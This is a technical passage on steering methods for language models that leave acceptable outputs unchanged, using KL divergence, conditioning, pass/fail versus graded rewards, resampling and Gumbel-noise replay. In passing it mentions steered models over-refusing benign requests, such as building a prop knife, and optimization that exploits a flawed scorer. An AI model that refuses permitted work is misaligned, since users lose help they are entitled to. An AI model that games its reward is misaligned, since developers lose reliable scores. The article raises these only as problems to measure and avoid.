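# Steering Methods That Leave Already-Acceptable Model Outputs Unchanged

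## What it means to leave an acceptable output untouched

Developers who adjust a language model usually want to change one behavior and keep the rest. For example, they might want it to stop insulting people but answer questions about tax or Python exactly as before. They can use several families of methods for this, but most also change some replies that were already acceptable. Whether that counts as damage depends partly on what a developer means by leaving a reply alone. The phrase has at least three meanings, and in practice a method can satisfy one but not another.

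### How a model produces a reply

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text. Given a prompt, every possible reply has some probability, usually a tiny one. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a count of about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token continuations. That is too many to list, so the model works one token at a time. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

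At each step, the network turns the text so far into activations, which are long lists of numbers computed layer by layer. From the final list it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that are positive and sum to one. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, four candidate tokens with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 get probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

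Sampling picks one of these tokens. The computer lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number and takes the token whose interval contains it. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Before the softmax, it divides the logits by a setting called temperature. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the 64% in the example becomes 87%. As the temperature approaches 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Changing one early token can change the rest of a reply, because each token is part of the context for all later ones.

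Suppose a company runs an assistant whose replies must contain no insults, and 80% of them already contain none. The model before any intervention is the reference model, and that 80% are its acceptable outputs. The figure is realistic, since *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) reports that its unmodified models gave harmless replies 76% to 86% of the time on three sets of safety prompts. With 80% of replies already acceptable, an intervention that touches every reply touches four acceptable ones for each one that contains an insult, and it would touch 99 if 99% were already acceptable.

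### Four places to intervene

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. A developer finds a direction that corresponds to some trait, often by averaging the activations on examples that show the trait and subtracting the average on examples that show its opposite. The developer then adds this direction, called the steering vector, to the activations. In an early demonstration, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a vector made from "Love" minus "Hate" changed the continuation of "I hate you because" from "you are a liar" to "you are the best person in my life".

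KL-regularized reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The model generates replies, a scoring function grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy of the original, as measured by KL divergence. In experiments in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), a method without any such constraint reached its maximum score very early, and by then the model had moved very far from the original.

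Before the model samples each token, guidance raises or lowers the candidates' probabilities based on a prediction about the reply each would lead to, such as a classifier's estimate of the chance that the finished reply will be acceptable.

An output filter checks a finished reply, or the part written so far, and passes or blocks it. Some filters prompt the model for another attempt, and others send the reply to a second model to rewrite.

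### Same text, same proportions, same scores

A simplified version of the assistant illustrates the three meanings of "untouched". A user asks why a program crashes, and the reference model has only four possible replies. The table gives the probability of each reply under the reference model and under three invented interventions. The first intervention resamples whenever the reply contains an insult. The second replaces each insulting reply with "What does the error message say?", which is one of the model's acceptable replies. The third shifts the whole model slightly towards politeness.

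| Reply | Reference model | Redraw insults | Swap insults for the question | Nudge towards politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 40% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Short explanation | 24% | 30% | 24% | 20% |
| Question about the error message | 16% | 20% | 36% | 26% |
| Explanation with an insult | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The strictest standard for a single reply requires the modified system to write exactly what the reference model would have written, whenever that text is acceptable. Sampling is random, so the comparison only makes sense if both systems use the same random numbers. Redrawing only unacceptable replies meets this standard, because an acceptable first draw goes to the user unchanged.

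A looser requirement is that acceptable replies keep their relative probabilities. *AdapTrack* (2025), a method for forcing a model's output into a required format, aims to keep the ratio P(s)/P(s′) the same after the constraint as before it for any two valid outputs s and s′. In the table, the full explanation is 1.67 times as likely as the short one, both before and after redrawing. A developer could get the same 50%, 30% and 20% by deleting the insulting reply in advance and drawing once from what remains, but this version fails the same-text test. A random number of 0.45, for example, picks the short explanation from the reference model and the full explanation after the deletion. About a third of the draws that were already acceptable now produce a different acceptable reply. Users couldn't distinguish this method from redrawing, because each reply has the same probability under both.

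The swap does the reverse. It leaves every clean draw unchanged, word for word, but makes the question more than twice as common because the question replaces every insult. The order from strict to loose therefore has a limitation, because a same-text rule covers only the replies that were already acceptable and doesn't restrict what replaces the others.

Real systems can distort the probabilities of acceptable outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a grammar for five-digit binary strings permits only 00000 and the sixteen strings that begin with 1. If a model finds every string equally likely, restricting it to the grammar should give each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. The usual technique blocks any digit that would rule out a valid ending, so every output is valid. But the model still starts with 0 half the time,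 and the grammar then allows only more zeros, so 00000 appears 8.5 times as often as it should.

The loosest requirement, and the one teams usually check, is that benchmark scores stay about the same. A method can meet it while rewriting most of the text. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small model with greedy decoding on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks, then repeated the test with the model's running record of the conversation stored in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This common shortcut makes a clean test because it is meant only to save memory, so nobody wanted any reply to change. Accuracy moved by 0.13 percentage points, but the text changed on 54% of the questions. Compared with one run of the original set-up, 63 answers went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so their effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out.

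Part of that 54% is noise. Restarting the unmodified model changed 25% of its texts, because the arithmetic on a busy chip depends slightly on which requests share a batch. When Rane repeated the test with software that removes this dependence, restarts reproduced every text exactly, but the shortcut still changed 58% of them. Only about 4% of answers switched between right and wrong, so most of these changes did not affect the grade. Accuracy in the repeat fell by 0.47 points, with a margin of error just too wide to rule out a drop of a full point. A reworded but equally correct answer may not matter to a student, but it might break a program that parses the output.

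Such cancellation is common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they differed in which questions they got right.

### Small everywhere, or zero where acceptable

The nudge in the table's last column halves the probability of an insult and slightly changes the probability of every other reply. It moves 14 points of probability in total, while redrawing moves 20. By that measure the nudge is the smaller change, partly because it leaves half the insults in place. Unlike redrawing, however, it changes the relative probabilities of the acceptable replies.

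A steering method can be limited to small changes, or it can leave acceptable outputs unchanged, and neither property implies the other. If a fifth of a model's replies are insulting, a filter that replaces each of them with a completely different reply makes drastic changes to that fifth and leaves the rest unchanged.

Ordinary activation steering can at best keep its changes to an output small. The standard method, which Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) use for the experiments in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, adds the same vector at every generated token without checking whether the reply needs correcting. More careful versions limit the size of the change. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tune their vectors to raise a reward and penalize each vector according to how far it shifts the token probabilities. This penalty makes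 the changes smaller but does not confine them to bad replies.

To leave an output exactly unchanged, a method needs a gate, a test that decides whether to intervene at all. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), two methods steer only the tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary, and they preserved general capabilities better than uniform steering did. Guidance can also be applied with or without a gate. The common approach, which has no gate, multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows with its estimated safety, so if one of two perfectly safe tokens is rated slightly safer, the odds shift in its favour. Einbinder and colleagues instead bar the tokens whose estimated chance of a safe ending falls below a threshold and leave the rest in their original proportions. However, as the binary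 strings show, keeping the proportions at each step does not guarantee keeping them over whole replies.

A gate can also change a reply that would have been safe anyway, which Einbinder and colleagues call an "unnecessary intervention." This happens when the estimate dips below the threshold partway through the reply. For example, an answer that quotes an insult to explain why it hurts could easily trigger a gate for the insult-free assistant.

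Whether a gate should read the prompt or the reply depends on how the insults are spread across prompts, which the 80% figure doesn't show. If four prompts in five never draw an insult and the fifth always does, a gate that reads only the prompt is enough, because the harmless prompts are benign inputs, on which the intervention should change nothing. If every prompt draws an insult one time in five, the same prompt leads to both good and bad replies, and only a gate that reads the reply can separate them.

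### Why developers care, and when they want the change

One worry is lost capability, since steering could harm qualities that a safety score doesn't measure, such as helpfulness, fluency and style. Adarsh and colleagues compared steered and unsteered text from three models on 15 features that the steering didn't target, including formality, reasoning depth and ambiguity. The feature shifted by a statistically significant amount in 424 of 495 tests. The shifts were therefore widespread, but the count gives little indication of their size, and the scores came from another language model that agreed only moderately with a human on most features. Perplexity, the usual automatic check on text quality, tracked these shifts poorly, with no correlation above 0.38.

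Another is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a request it should have answered. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, give the example of someone who wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A developer who steers a model away from violent content can easily make it refuse this request too.

Users notice regressions even when a model's average performance improves, because a higher average doesn't help someone who relied on an answer that is now wrong. Researchers call it a negative flip when an old version of a model answers a question correctly and the new version gets it wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures negative flips as a share of the answers that used to be right.

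Changing an acceptable output is not always a fault. An acceptable reply meets the target, but the target is often easy to meet. A refusal to discuss prop knives contains no insults, so the example company would count it as acceptable, but instructions would be more useful to the person building the prop. Some methods are designed to find such improvements. Best-of-N sampling draws several replies and keeps the one with the highest score, even if the first was fine. Entesari and colleagues likewise return the highest-scoring reply that their search finds. Both methods depend on the quality of the score, and Entesari and colleagues warn that hard optimization against an imperfect scorer can favour replies that exploit its flaws over replies that are better.

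A developer who wants better replies as well as clean ones can include that in the target, and a needless refusal then no longer counts as acceptable. Changing an output that is still acceptable brings no gain. *MUSCLE* (2024), which presents a method for updating models without upsetting their users, applies this even to wrong answers, arguing that a new model that cannot improve on the old prediction should at least stay consistent with what users expect.

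## The smallest change that meets a target

How much a model has to change depends on how its developer states the target. If the target concerns only how often replies are acceptable, the closest model that meets it keeps the acceptable replies in their original proportions. When the target is a higher average score, even the closest model usually shifts probability from some acceptable replies to others. Both results can be derived in a few lines of algebra once "closest" is defined.

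### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to a reply y, and q(y) for its probability after the intervention. Then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible replies. To estimate it, a developer could draw many replies from the modified model, work out how many times more likely each one has become, take the natural logarithm of each ratio and average the results. The unit is the nat. If every reply that the modified model writes has become 1.25 times as likely, the divergence is log 1.25, or 0.223 nats.

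KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1. Setting x = p(y)/q(y) and averaging over q gives −KL(q‖p) ≤ Σ q(y) [p(y)/q(y) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives many classical results from this property of KL divergence and one line of algebra.

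The order of the two distributions matters. If the modified model q never writes a reply that the reference model p sometimes writes, that reply adds nothing to KL(q‖p) but makes KL(p‖q) infinite. A developer who wants to eliminate bad replies therefore needs KL(q‖p).

Divergence also accumulates over a long reply. Entesari and colleagues write the divergence between whole replies as a sum over token positions. Each term is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over texts the steered model writes. A barely noticeable 0.01 nats per token would add up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

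### When every reply must be acceptable

This example reuses the insult-free assistant with slightly different numbers. The reference model now gives a full explanation of the crash with probability 0.50, a short explanation with probability 0.20, a question about the error message with probability 0.10, and an explanation that contains an insult with probability 0.20. The first three replies form the acceptable set A, so p(A), the total probability of A, is 0.80.

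Suppose the target is no insults at all. Many models would meet it, including one that always asks about the error message. The closest to the reference model is the reference model conditioned on A. It gives unacceptable replies a probability of zero and divides all the other probabilities by p(A):

p_A(y) = p(y) / p(A) for every y in A.

The acceptable replies now have probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, in the same proportions as before.

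Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give a short proof that no other insult-free model is closer. If q writes only acceptable replies, then p(y) = p(A) × p_A(y) for each of them. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_A) − log p(A).

The last term does not depend on q, and KL(q‖p_A) is zero only when q equals p_A. The smallest possible value of KL(q‖p) is therefore −log p(A), which is 0.223 nats for the assistant.

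The same equation gives the size of the change for every alternative. If the assistant replaces each insult with the question, the acceptable replies have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and the change is 0.330 nats. If it always gives the full explanation, the change is 0.693 nats.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a similar swap did far worse. They required 30-token texts from a small model, Gemma-2B, to contain the word "amazing", which only 0.23% of its texts did. One of their samplers let the model write 29 tokens, then forced "amazing" as the last token if the word had not yet appeared. Every output met the requirement, and texts that already contained the word were left unchanged. But nearly all the outputs were unrelated texts with "amazing" added at the end. The divergence of the conditioned distribution from this sampler was 6.06 nats. This is close to log 435, or about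 6.1, as expected, because conditioning makes each naturally "amazing" text about 435 times as likely, while the sampler leaves almost all of them as rare as before.

### When some bad replies are tolerable

A developer might instead require that at least a share c of replies be acceptable. If p(A) is already c or more, the closest model is the reference model itself. Otherwise, the closest model multiplies the probability of every acceptable reply by one number and the probability of every unacceptable reply by another, so that the acceptable replies' probabilities add up to exactly c.

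A decomposition in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why. Let U be the set of unacceptable replies, and let a subscript mark a distribution conditioned on one of the two sets. Then

KL(q‖p) = D(q(A), p(A)) + q(A) × KL(q_A‖p_A) + q(U) × KL(q_U‖p_U),

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

The D term measures how much the total probability of an acceptable reply changes. The term with q_A measures how much the relative probabilities of the acceptable replies change, and the term with q_U measures this for the unacceptable ones. (For KL(p‖q), p and q are swapped throughout, so the weights become p(A) and p(U).) The paper's training method, CoKL, penalizes only changes in the relative probabilities of correct replies, since the other two terms would keep a model close to its old error rate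 and its old errors.

A target for the share of acceptable replies constrains only q(A), so rearranging either group would move the model further from the original without helping to meet the target. The closest model therefore sets both rearrangement terms to zero. The D term grows as q(A) rises above p(A), so the closest model has q(A) = c.

For the assistant, raising the acceptable share from 80% to 90% requires a change of at least 0.037 nats. Reaching 99% requires 0.181 nats, and reaching 100% requires 0.223, so the last percentage point takes a larger change than the first ten. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the general formula, which shows that the required change rises more and more steeply towards 100% but stays finite.

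### When the average score must rise

Many graders give a score instead of a verdict. Suppose a grader gives reply y a score r(y), and the developer wants an average score of at least c. If the reference model falls short, the closest model that reaches c is an exponential tilt:

q(y) = p(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z.

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ is a positive number chosen so that the average score is exactly c. This shifts probability from low-scoring replies to high-scoring ones, even when the low-scoring replies were acceptable.

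The proof resembles the one for conditioning. Write p_λ for the tilted distribution. For any q,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_λ) + λ × (average score under q) − log Z.

If the average score under q is at least c, the right-hand side is at least λc − log Z, and it equals that value only when q is the tilted distribution.

Now the assistant's grader prefers brevity. It gives the short explanation 1.0, the question 0.8, the full explanation 0.6 and the insult 0. The reference model's average score is 0.58, and conditioning on acceptable replies would raise it to 0.725. A tilt reaches the same average with a divergence of 0.111 nats, half that of conditioning. But the tilt lowers the probability of the full explanation from 0.50 to 0.455 and raises that of the short one from 0.20 to 0.351, and 6.8% of replies still contain an insult. Of these two ways to reach the same average, only the one with the smaller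 divergence disturbs the balance of acceptable replies.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* handles both kinds of target in one framework. For example, a developer could require every text to be about sports and half of the texts to mention a female character. Conditioning enforces the first requirement, which applies to every text, and tilting enforces the second, which applies to the average. Because mentioning a female character is a yes-or-no feature, tilting only rescales the probabilities of two groups of texts, those that mention one and those that don't. The problem in the assistant's case arises because the grader has more than two scores.

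### Pass/fail and graded rewards

Developers who use KL-regularized reinforcement learning don't set a target in advance. They maximize

(average reward) − β × KL(q‖p),

where β sets the price of each nat. The best possible q is again an exponential tilt, with λ = 1/β:

q(y) is proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To see this, call the tilted distribution q\*. The quantity to maximize equals β log Z − β KL(q‖q\*), which is largest when q = q\*. Dymetman traces this old formula through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

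For any two replies y and y′, the formula implies

q(y)/q(y′) = p(y)/p(y′) × exp([r(y) − r(y′)]/β).

Two replies keep the same relative probability if and only if they have the same reward. A pass/fail reward gives 1 to every acceptable reply and 0 to every other, so it leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable replies unchanged. A graded reward changes them if it scores some acceptable replies higher than others.

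With a pass/fail reward, the total probability of an acceptable reply also has a simple formula, which *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives:

q(A) = sigmoid(logit p(A) + 1/β).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the sigmoid function turns it back into a probability. The reward adds 1/β to the logit, which multiplies the odds of an acceptable reply by exp(1/β). For the assistant, those odds start at 4 to 1. With β = 0.5, they rise to about 29.6 to 1, a probability of 96.7%.

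The table compares the results for the assistant. In the last row, the developer caps the grader's scores at 0.6, the lowest score of any acceptable reply.

| Model | Full explanation | Short explanation | Question | Insult | KL(q‖p), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Conditioned on acceptable replies | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Pass/fail reward, β = 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.242 | 0.121 | 0.033 | 0.124 |
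| Graded reward, β = 0.2 | 0.221 | 0.654 | 0.120 | 0.004 | 0.600 |
| Graded reward capped at 0.6, β = 0.2 | 0.617 | 0.247 | 0.123 | 0.012 | 0.174 |

The graded reward nearly eliminates insults, but it also cuts the probability of the full explanation, which was already acceptable, from 0.50 to 0.22. By the three-term decomposition, only 0.201 of the 0.600 nats comes from the drop in insults. The other 0.399, about two-thirds, comes from shifting probability among replies that were already acceptable.

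The cap removes this rearrangement because all three acceptable replies now receive 0.6. The assistant produces slightly more insults, 1.2% instead of 0.4%, but the divergence is less than a third as large. This only works if the cap is no higher than the lowest score among the acceptable replies. With a cap of 0.7, the full explanation would still receive less than the other two and become less likely relative to them. A developer who prefers short explanations wouldn't want the cap.

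Changing β doesn't solve the problem. A large β keeps the acceptable replies close to their old proportions but leaves more insults in place. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a pass/fail reward, the optimum approaches the conditioned reference model as β shrinks. With the graded reward, shrinking β instead makes the highest-scoring reply displace the others, and at β = 0.05 the assistant would give the short explanation 99% of the time.

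A model that already meets a fixed target of 90% needs no change, but a pass/fail reward with a KL penalty still favours change as long as any reply fails. With β = 0.5, a prompt that already draws acceptable replies 99% of the time moves to 99.9%, while a prompt that starts at 10% reaches only 45%. Dymetman therefore recommends thinking in terms of the target rate. Reaching 90% requires a β of about 0.23 from a starting point of 10% and about 0.45 from 50%, so the same β can produce very different rates in different models.

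The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also affects the result. With a pass/fail reward and a penalty of β × KL(p‖q), the best model still keeps the proportions within each group, but at β = 0.5 only 93.0% of the assistant's outputs are acceptable.

### Resampling changes the fewest replies

Conditioning specifies how likely each reply should be but not how to produce it. The simplest procedure is to redraw, as before, until an acceptable reply comes up. A given acceptable reply y can come out on the first draw, after one failure, after two failures and so on. Its total probability is

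p(y) + [1 − p(A)] p(y) + [1 − p(A)]² p(y) + … = p(y) / p(A),

which is exactly the conditioned distribution.

This procedure changes the output only when the first draw is unacceptable, so it changes a fraction 1 − p(A) of outputs, which is 20% for the assistant. No method that eliminates insults can change fewer, because it has to replace every unacceptable draw.

Resampling therefore minimizes both the number of changed outputs and the KL divergence. Other methods can achieve just one of these. Replacing insults with the question also changes only 20% of outputs, but its KL divergence is 0.330 nats. Deleting the insult in advance gives the minimum KL divergence of 0.223 nats, but it changes 42.5% of outputs when the random numbers are the same and the replies are in the table's order.

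The procedure also works for a looser target. To go from 80% to 90% acceptable outputs, the assistant can let a random half of its insults through and resample the other half, which changes 10% of outputs. Again, no method can change fewer, because raising the acceptable share by ten points requires changing at least 10% of outputs.

An intervention can leave every acceptable draw unchanged if and only if it makes no acceptable reply less likely. If an acceptable reply does become less likely, some draws of it must change to something else. Under the graded reward, the full explanation loses 28 percentage points, so at least 28% of all outputs must change from a full explanation to another reply. Better engineering can't avoid this, because it follows from the probabilities alone. If no acceptable reply loses probability, the developer can keep every acceptable draw and change only unacceptable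 ones into the replies that need more probability. Conditioning, the pass/fail reward and the capped reward all make this possible, but whether a real system keeps every acceptable draw depends on how it draws its replies.

These results assume a check that always recognizes an acceptable reply, but real filters make mistakes. The results also describe ideal distributions, which a model may be unable to match. Entesari and colleagues point out that steering vectors generally cannot produce the tilted distribution that is optimal for a given reward.

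Training has a limit too. Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and some checks, no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce the conditioned distribution. Their proof assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. They imagine a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a check that accepts only correct solutions. A model that matched the conditioned distribution would write only solvable puzzles. The probability it assigned to a puzzle would then quickly reveal whether the puzzle was solvable, but no fast method for this exists if P ≠ NP.

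Resampling avoids this limit because it doesn't require predicting whether an unfinished reply will turn out well. But it can take a lot of computation, because it needs an average of 1/p(A) draws per reply. The assistant needed 1.25 draws, while the texts that had to contain "amazing" needed about 435.

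## Measuring change in individual outputs

Developers have to estimate collateral change from samples. They usually test on benign inputs, such as questions about tax or Python for the insult-free assistant. They can compare the original and steered models' token probabilities, the texts the models generate, or the grades those texts receive. These comparisons often give different results, so a method can look harmless on one and disruptive on another.

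### Comparing token probabilities

The measurement that needs the least compute compares the original and steered models on a fixed reply. Given the same prompt and the same preceding tokens, each model produces probabilities for the next token. The developer computes the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each token of the reply, then sums the results or averages them per token. Neither model has to generate text, so this takes a single pass through each.

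As the previous section noted, KL(q‖p) averages over text from the changed model q. Averaging over text from the reference model p instead gives a different number. Entesari and colleagues define the divergence on the steered model's text but measure it on the reference model's, and they caution that this measurement does not capture all the changes in what the steered model writes.

The measured divergence can be much larger on the steered model's text than on the reference model's. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its replies with "Sorry" and the steered model opens 50% that way. After "Sorry", the models' later tokens diverge by a total of 20 nats, but after any other opening the two models continue identically. The first token contributes 1.6 nats whichever model's text is used. The later tokens add 1% of 20 nats on the reference model's text, for a total of 1.8 nats, and 50% of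 20 nats on the steered model's text, for a total of 11.6 nats.

The reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), averages over p, so text from the reference model is the right choice for measuring it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* scores text from both the old and new models and treats the results as separate measurements.

An average KL is also hard to convert into a number of changed tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed models with their originals and measured how often the most probable token changed. This rate closely matched total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. At a total variation of 0.02, roughly 2% of the top tokens changed. The factor for converting KL into a rate of changed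 tokens varied fourfold across models and test texts.

Much of this variation comes from averaging. An average of 0.01 nats over 100 tokens could mean 0.01 nats at every token, or 1 nat at one token and nothing at the other 99. The number of top tokens that change is roughly proportional to the square root of KL at each token, so the first case would produce about ten times as many changes. When Felicio compared pairs across different models and texts, the member with the lower KL had more changed tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation. Within one model and one text, KL almost never ranked a pair incorrectly. These results come from compression, and Felicio warns that the conversion from KL to changed tokens needs checking for fine-tuned models.

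Measurements on a fixed text don't show how changes build up when a model generates its own text. If each token independently had a 1% chance of changing, a 25-token reply would stay unchanged 78% of the time, but a 500-token reply would stay unchanged less than 1% of the time.

### Replaying the same random numbers

To compare the texts themselves, a developer has to give both models the same random numbers. The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible by separating a model's logits from the randomness of sampling.

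The sampler draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary. It can compute each one as −log(−log u), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. It adds each number to its token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) includes a proof that this procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

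In the earlier example, four tokens have logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If the noise values are 0.1, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the totals are 2.6, 2.95, 1.4 and −0.1, so the sampler picks the second token. If an intervention lowers that token's logit by 0.2, its total falls to 2.75, which is still the highest, and the output stays the same. If the intervention lowers the logit by 0.5, the total falls to 2.45 and the sampler picks the first token instead.

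For new replies, a developer can run both models from the same random seed. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, already uses the Gumbel-max trick in its default sampler, so sharing the noise requires nothing extra.

For a reply that already exists, the noise has usually been lost. Ravfogel and colleagues recover it with a procedure called hindsight sampling and then replay it:

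1. Run the reference model over the text and record the logits at each position.
2. Draw a total for the token that actually appeared. The highest total follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so draw from that distribution.
3. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winner's total.
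4. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get the noise.
5. Run the changed model on the same prompt. At each position, add the recovered noise to the new logits and pick the highest total. If the new text runs longer than the old one, draw fresh noise for the extra tokens.

Replaying the recovered noise through the unmodified model reproduces the original text exactly. But many sets of noise could have produced that text, and the procedure draws one at random, so the changed model can produce a different text if the noise is recovered again.

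The recovered noise is most meaningful when the reference model generated the text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) replay noise to write improved versions of student essays that stay close to the originals. The method worked much better after they trained their model on student writing, to which it had previously assigned low probability.

### What replay reveals about common interventions

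Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to look for side effects of several interventions on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. They edited facts in GPT2-XL's weights so that one version placed the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and another placed koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also tested instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, along with activation steering towards honesty and a different steering method that shifts text about men towards text about women.

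For each pair of models, the original model continued 500 Wikipedia sentences from their first five words, writing at most 25 tokens for each. The researchers then recovered the noise and replayed it through the changed model. Few of these sentences were about the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged.

The study measured how much each intervention changed the model's outputs by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, relative to the length of the text. Fact editing was the most precise intervention, with an edit distance of 10–15%. Steering and instruction tuning changed more of the text. In one output, for example, instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player. In another, the original model wrongly described an academic as a director of the US Securities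 and Exchange Commission, and the tuned model wrongly described the same person as a politician.

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute much of the divergence to small changes in early tokens, which quickly accumulate. Longer replies would therefore probably differ more than these 25-token ones.

A small edit distance can also mean that an intervention isn't very effective. In a separate test on 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the replayed versions placed it in Rome. The edit also changed unrelated details. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

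Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning. Changing "The drug is now safe" to "The drug is not safe" alters one letter, while a faithful paraphrase might alter most of them. When McNichols and colleagues asked four teachers to rate how similar rewritten summaries were to the originals, the ratings correlated at only 0.48 with a similarity score based on edit distance.

### The choice of noise is an assumption

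Sampling procedures that give every token the same probability can still differ in what a changed model would have written with the same random numbers. In the previous section, deleting the insulting reply before sampling changed 42.5% of outputs because the sampler laid the probabilities end to end. If the sampler instead adds Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each whole reply and picks the reply with the highest total, only the 20% of outputs that were insulting change, because any other reply that had the highest total still has it after the deletion.

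*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proves a general version of this property. Under Gumbel noise, a choice can switch from one option to another only if the second option's probability has grown by a larger factor than the first's. Gumbel noise therefore suits measuring unnecessary changes, but other kinds of noise also have this property. Ravfogel and colleagues justify using it partly by its long use in models of human choice, and McNichols and colleagues also describe it as a modeling choice. If the deployed sampler uses Gumbel noise, replay shows what that system would have written from the same seed. Otherwise, the result is partly hypothetical.

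If the total variation distance between two models' next-token probabilities is d, their sampled tokens must differ with probability at least d, however the random numbers are shared. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) shows that with Gumbel noise, they differ with probability at most 2d/(1 + d). When d is 0.1, between 10% and 18% of tokens differ with Gumbel noise. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) finds that Gumbel noise often comes close to the minimum.

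### Ideal probabilities, changed texts

Even a model with ideal probabilities can change acceptable texts when it writes one token at a time. Suppose the insult-free assistant starts half its replies with "The" and half with "You". Replies that start with "The" are always polite. Of those that start with "You", half are polite ("You need to open the file first") and half are insulting ("You clearly can't read"), so 75% of all replies are acceptable.

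The ideal model, conditioned on acceptable replies, starts with "The" two-thirds of the time and with "You" one-third of the time, and it always continues politely after "You". Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that when a choice between two tokens is rerun with the same Gumbel noise, it can switch only to the token that became more likely. So when we replay the original noise through the ideal model, every reply that started with "The" stays the same, while a third of those that started with "You" now start with "The".

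The noise for the first word is independent of the noise for later words, so it doesn't predict how a reply would have ended. The polite replies that start with "You" therefore switch as often as the insulting ones.

| Reference model's reply | Share of replies | Conditioned model, same noise | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The", polite | 1/2 | No change | No change |
| "You", polite | 1/4 | One-third switch to "The" | No change |
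| "You", insulting | 1/4 | All change | All change |

A third of the polite "You" replies is one-twelfth of all replies, or one in nine of the acceptable ones. Resampling changes none of these, because it decides whether to replace a reply only once the reply is complete. But any given reply has the same probability under both methods, so no measure based only on those probabilities can distinguish them. Both have a KL divergence of log(4/3), or 0.288 nats, from the reference model.

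Text comparisons can be misleading too. If the assistant replaces every insult with the same inoffensive question, a developer who rechecks only the outputs that were already acceptable will find no changes and miss the repeated question.

### Right answers lost and gained

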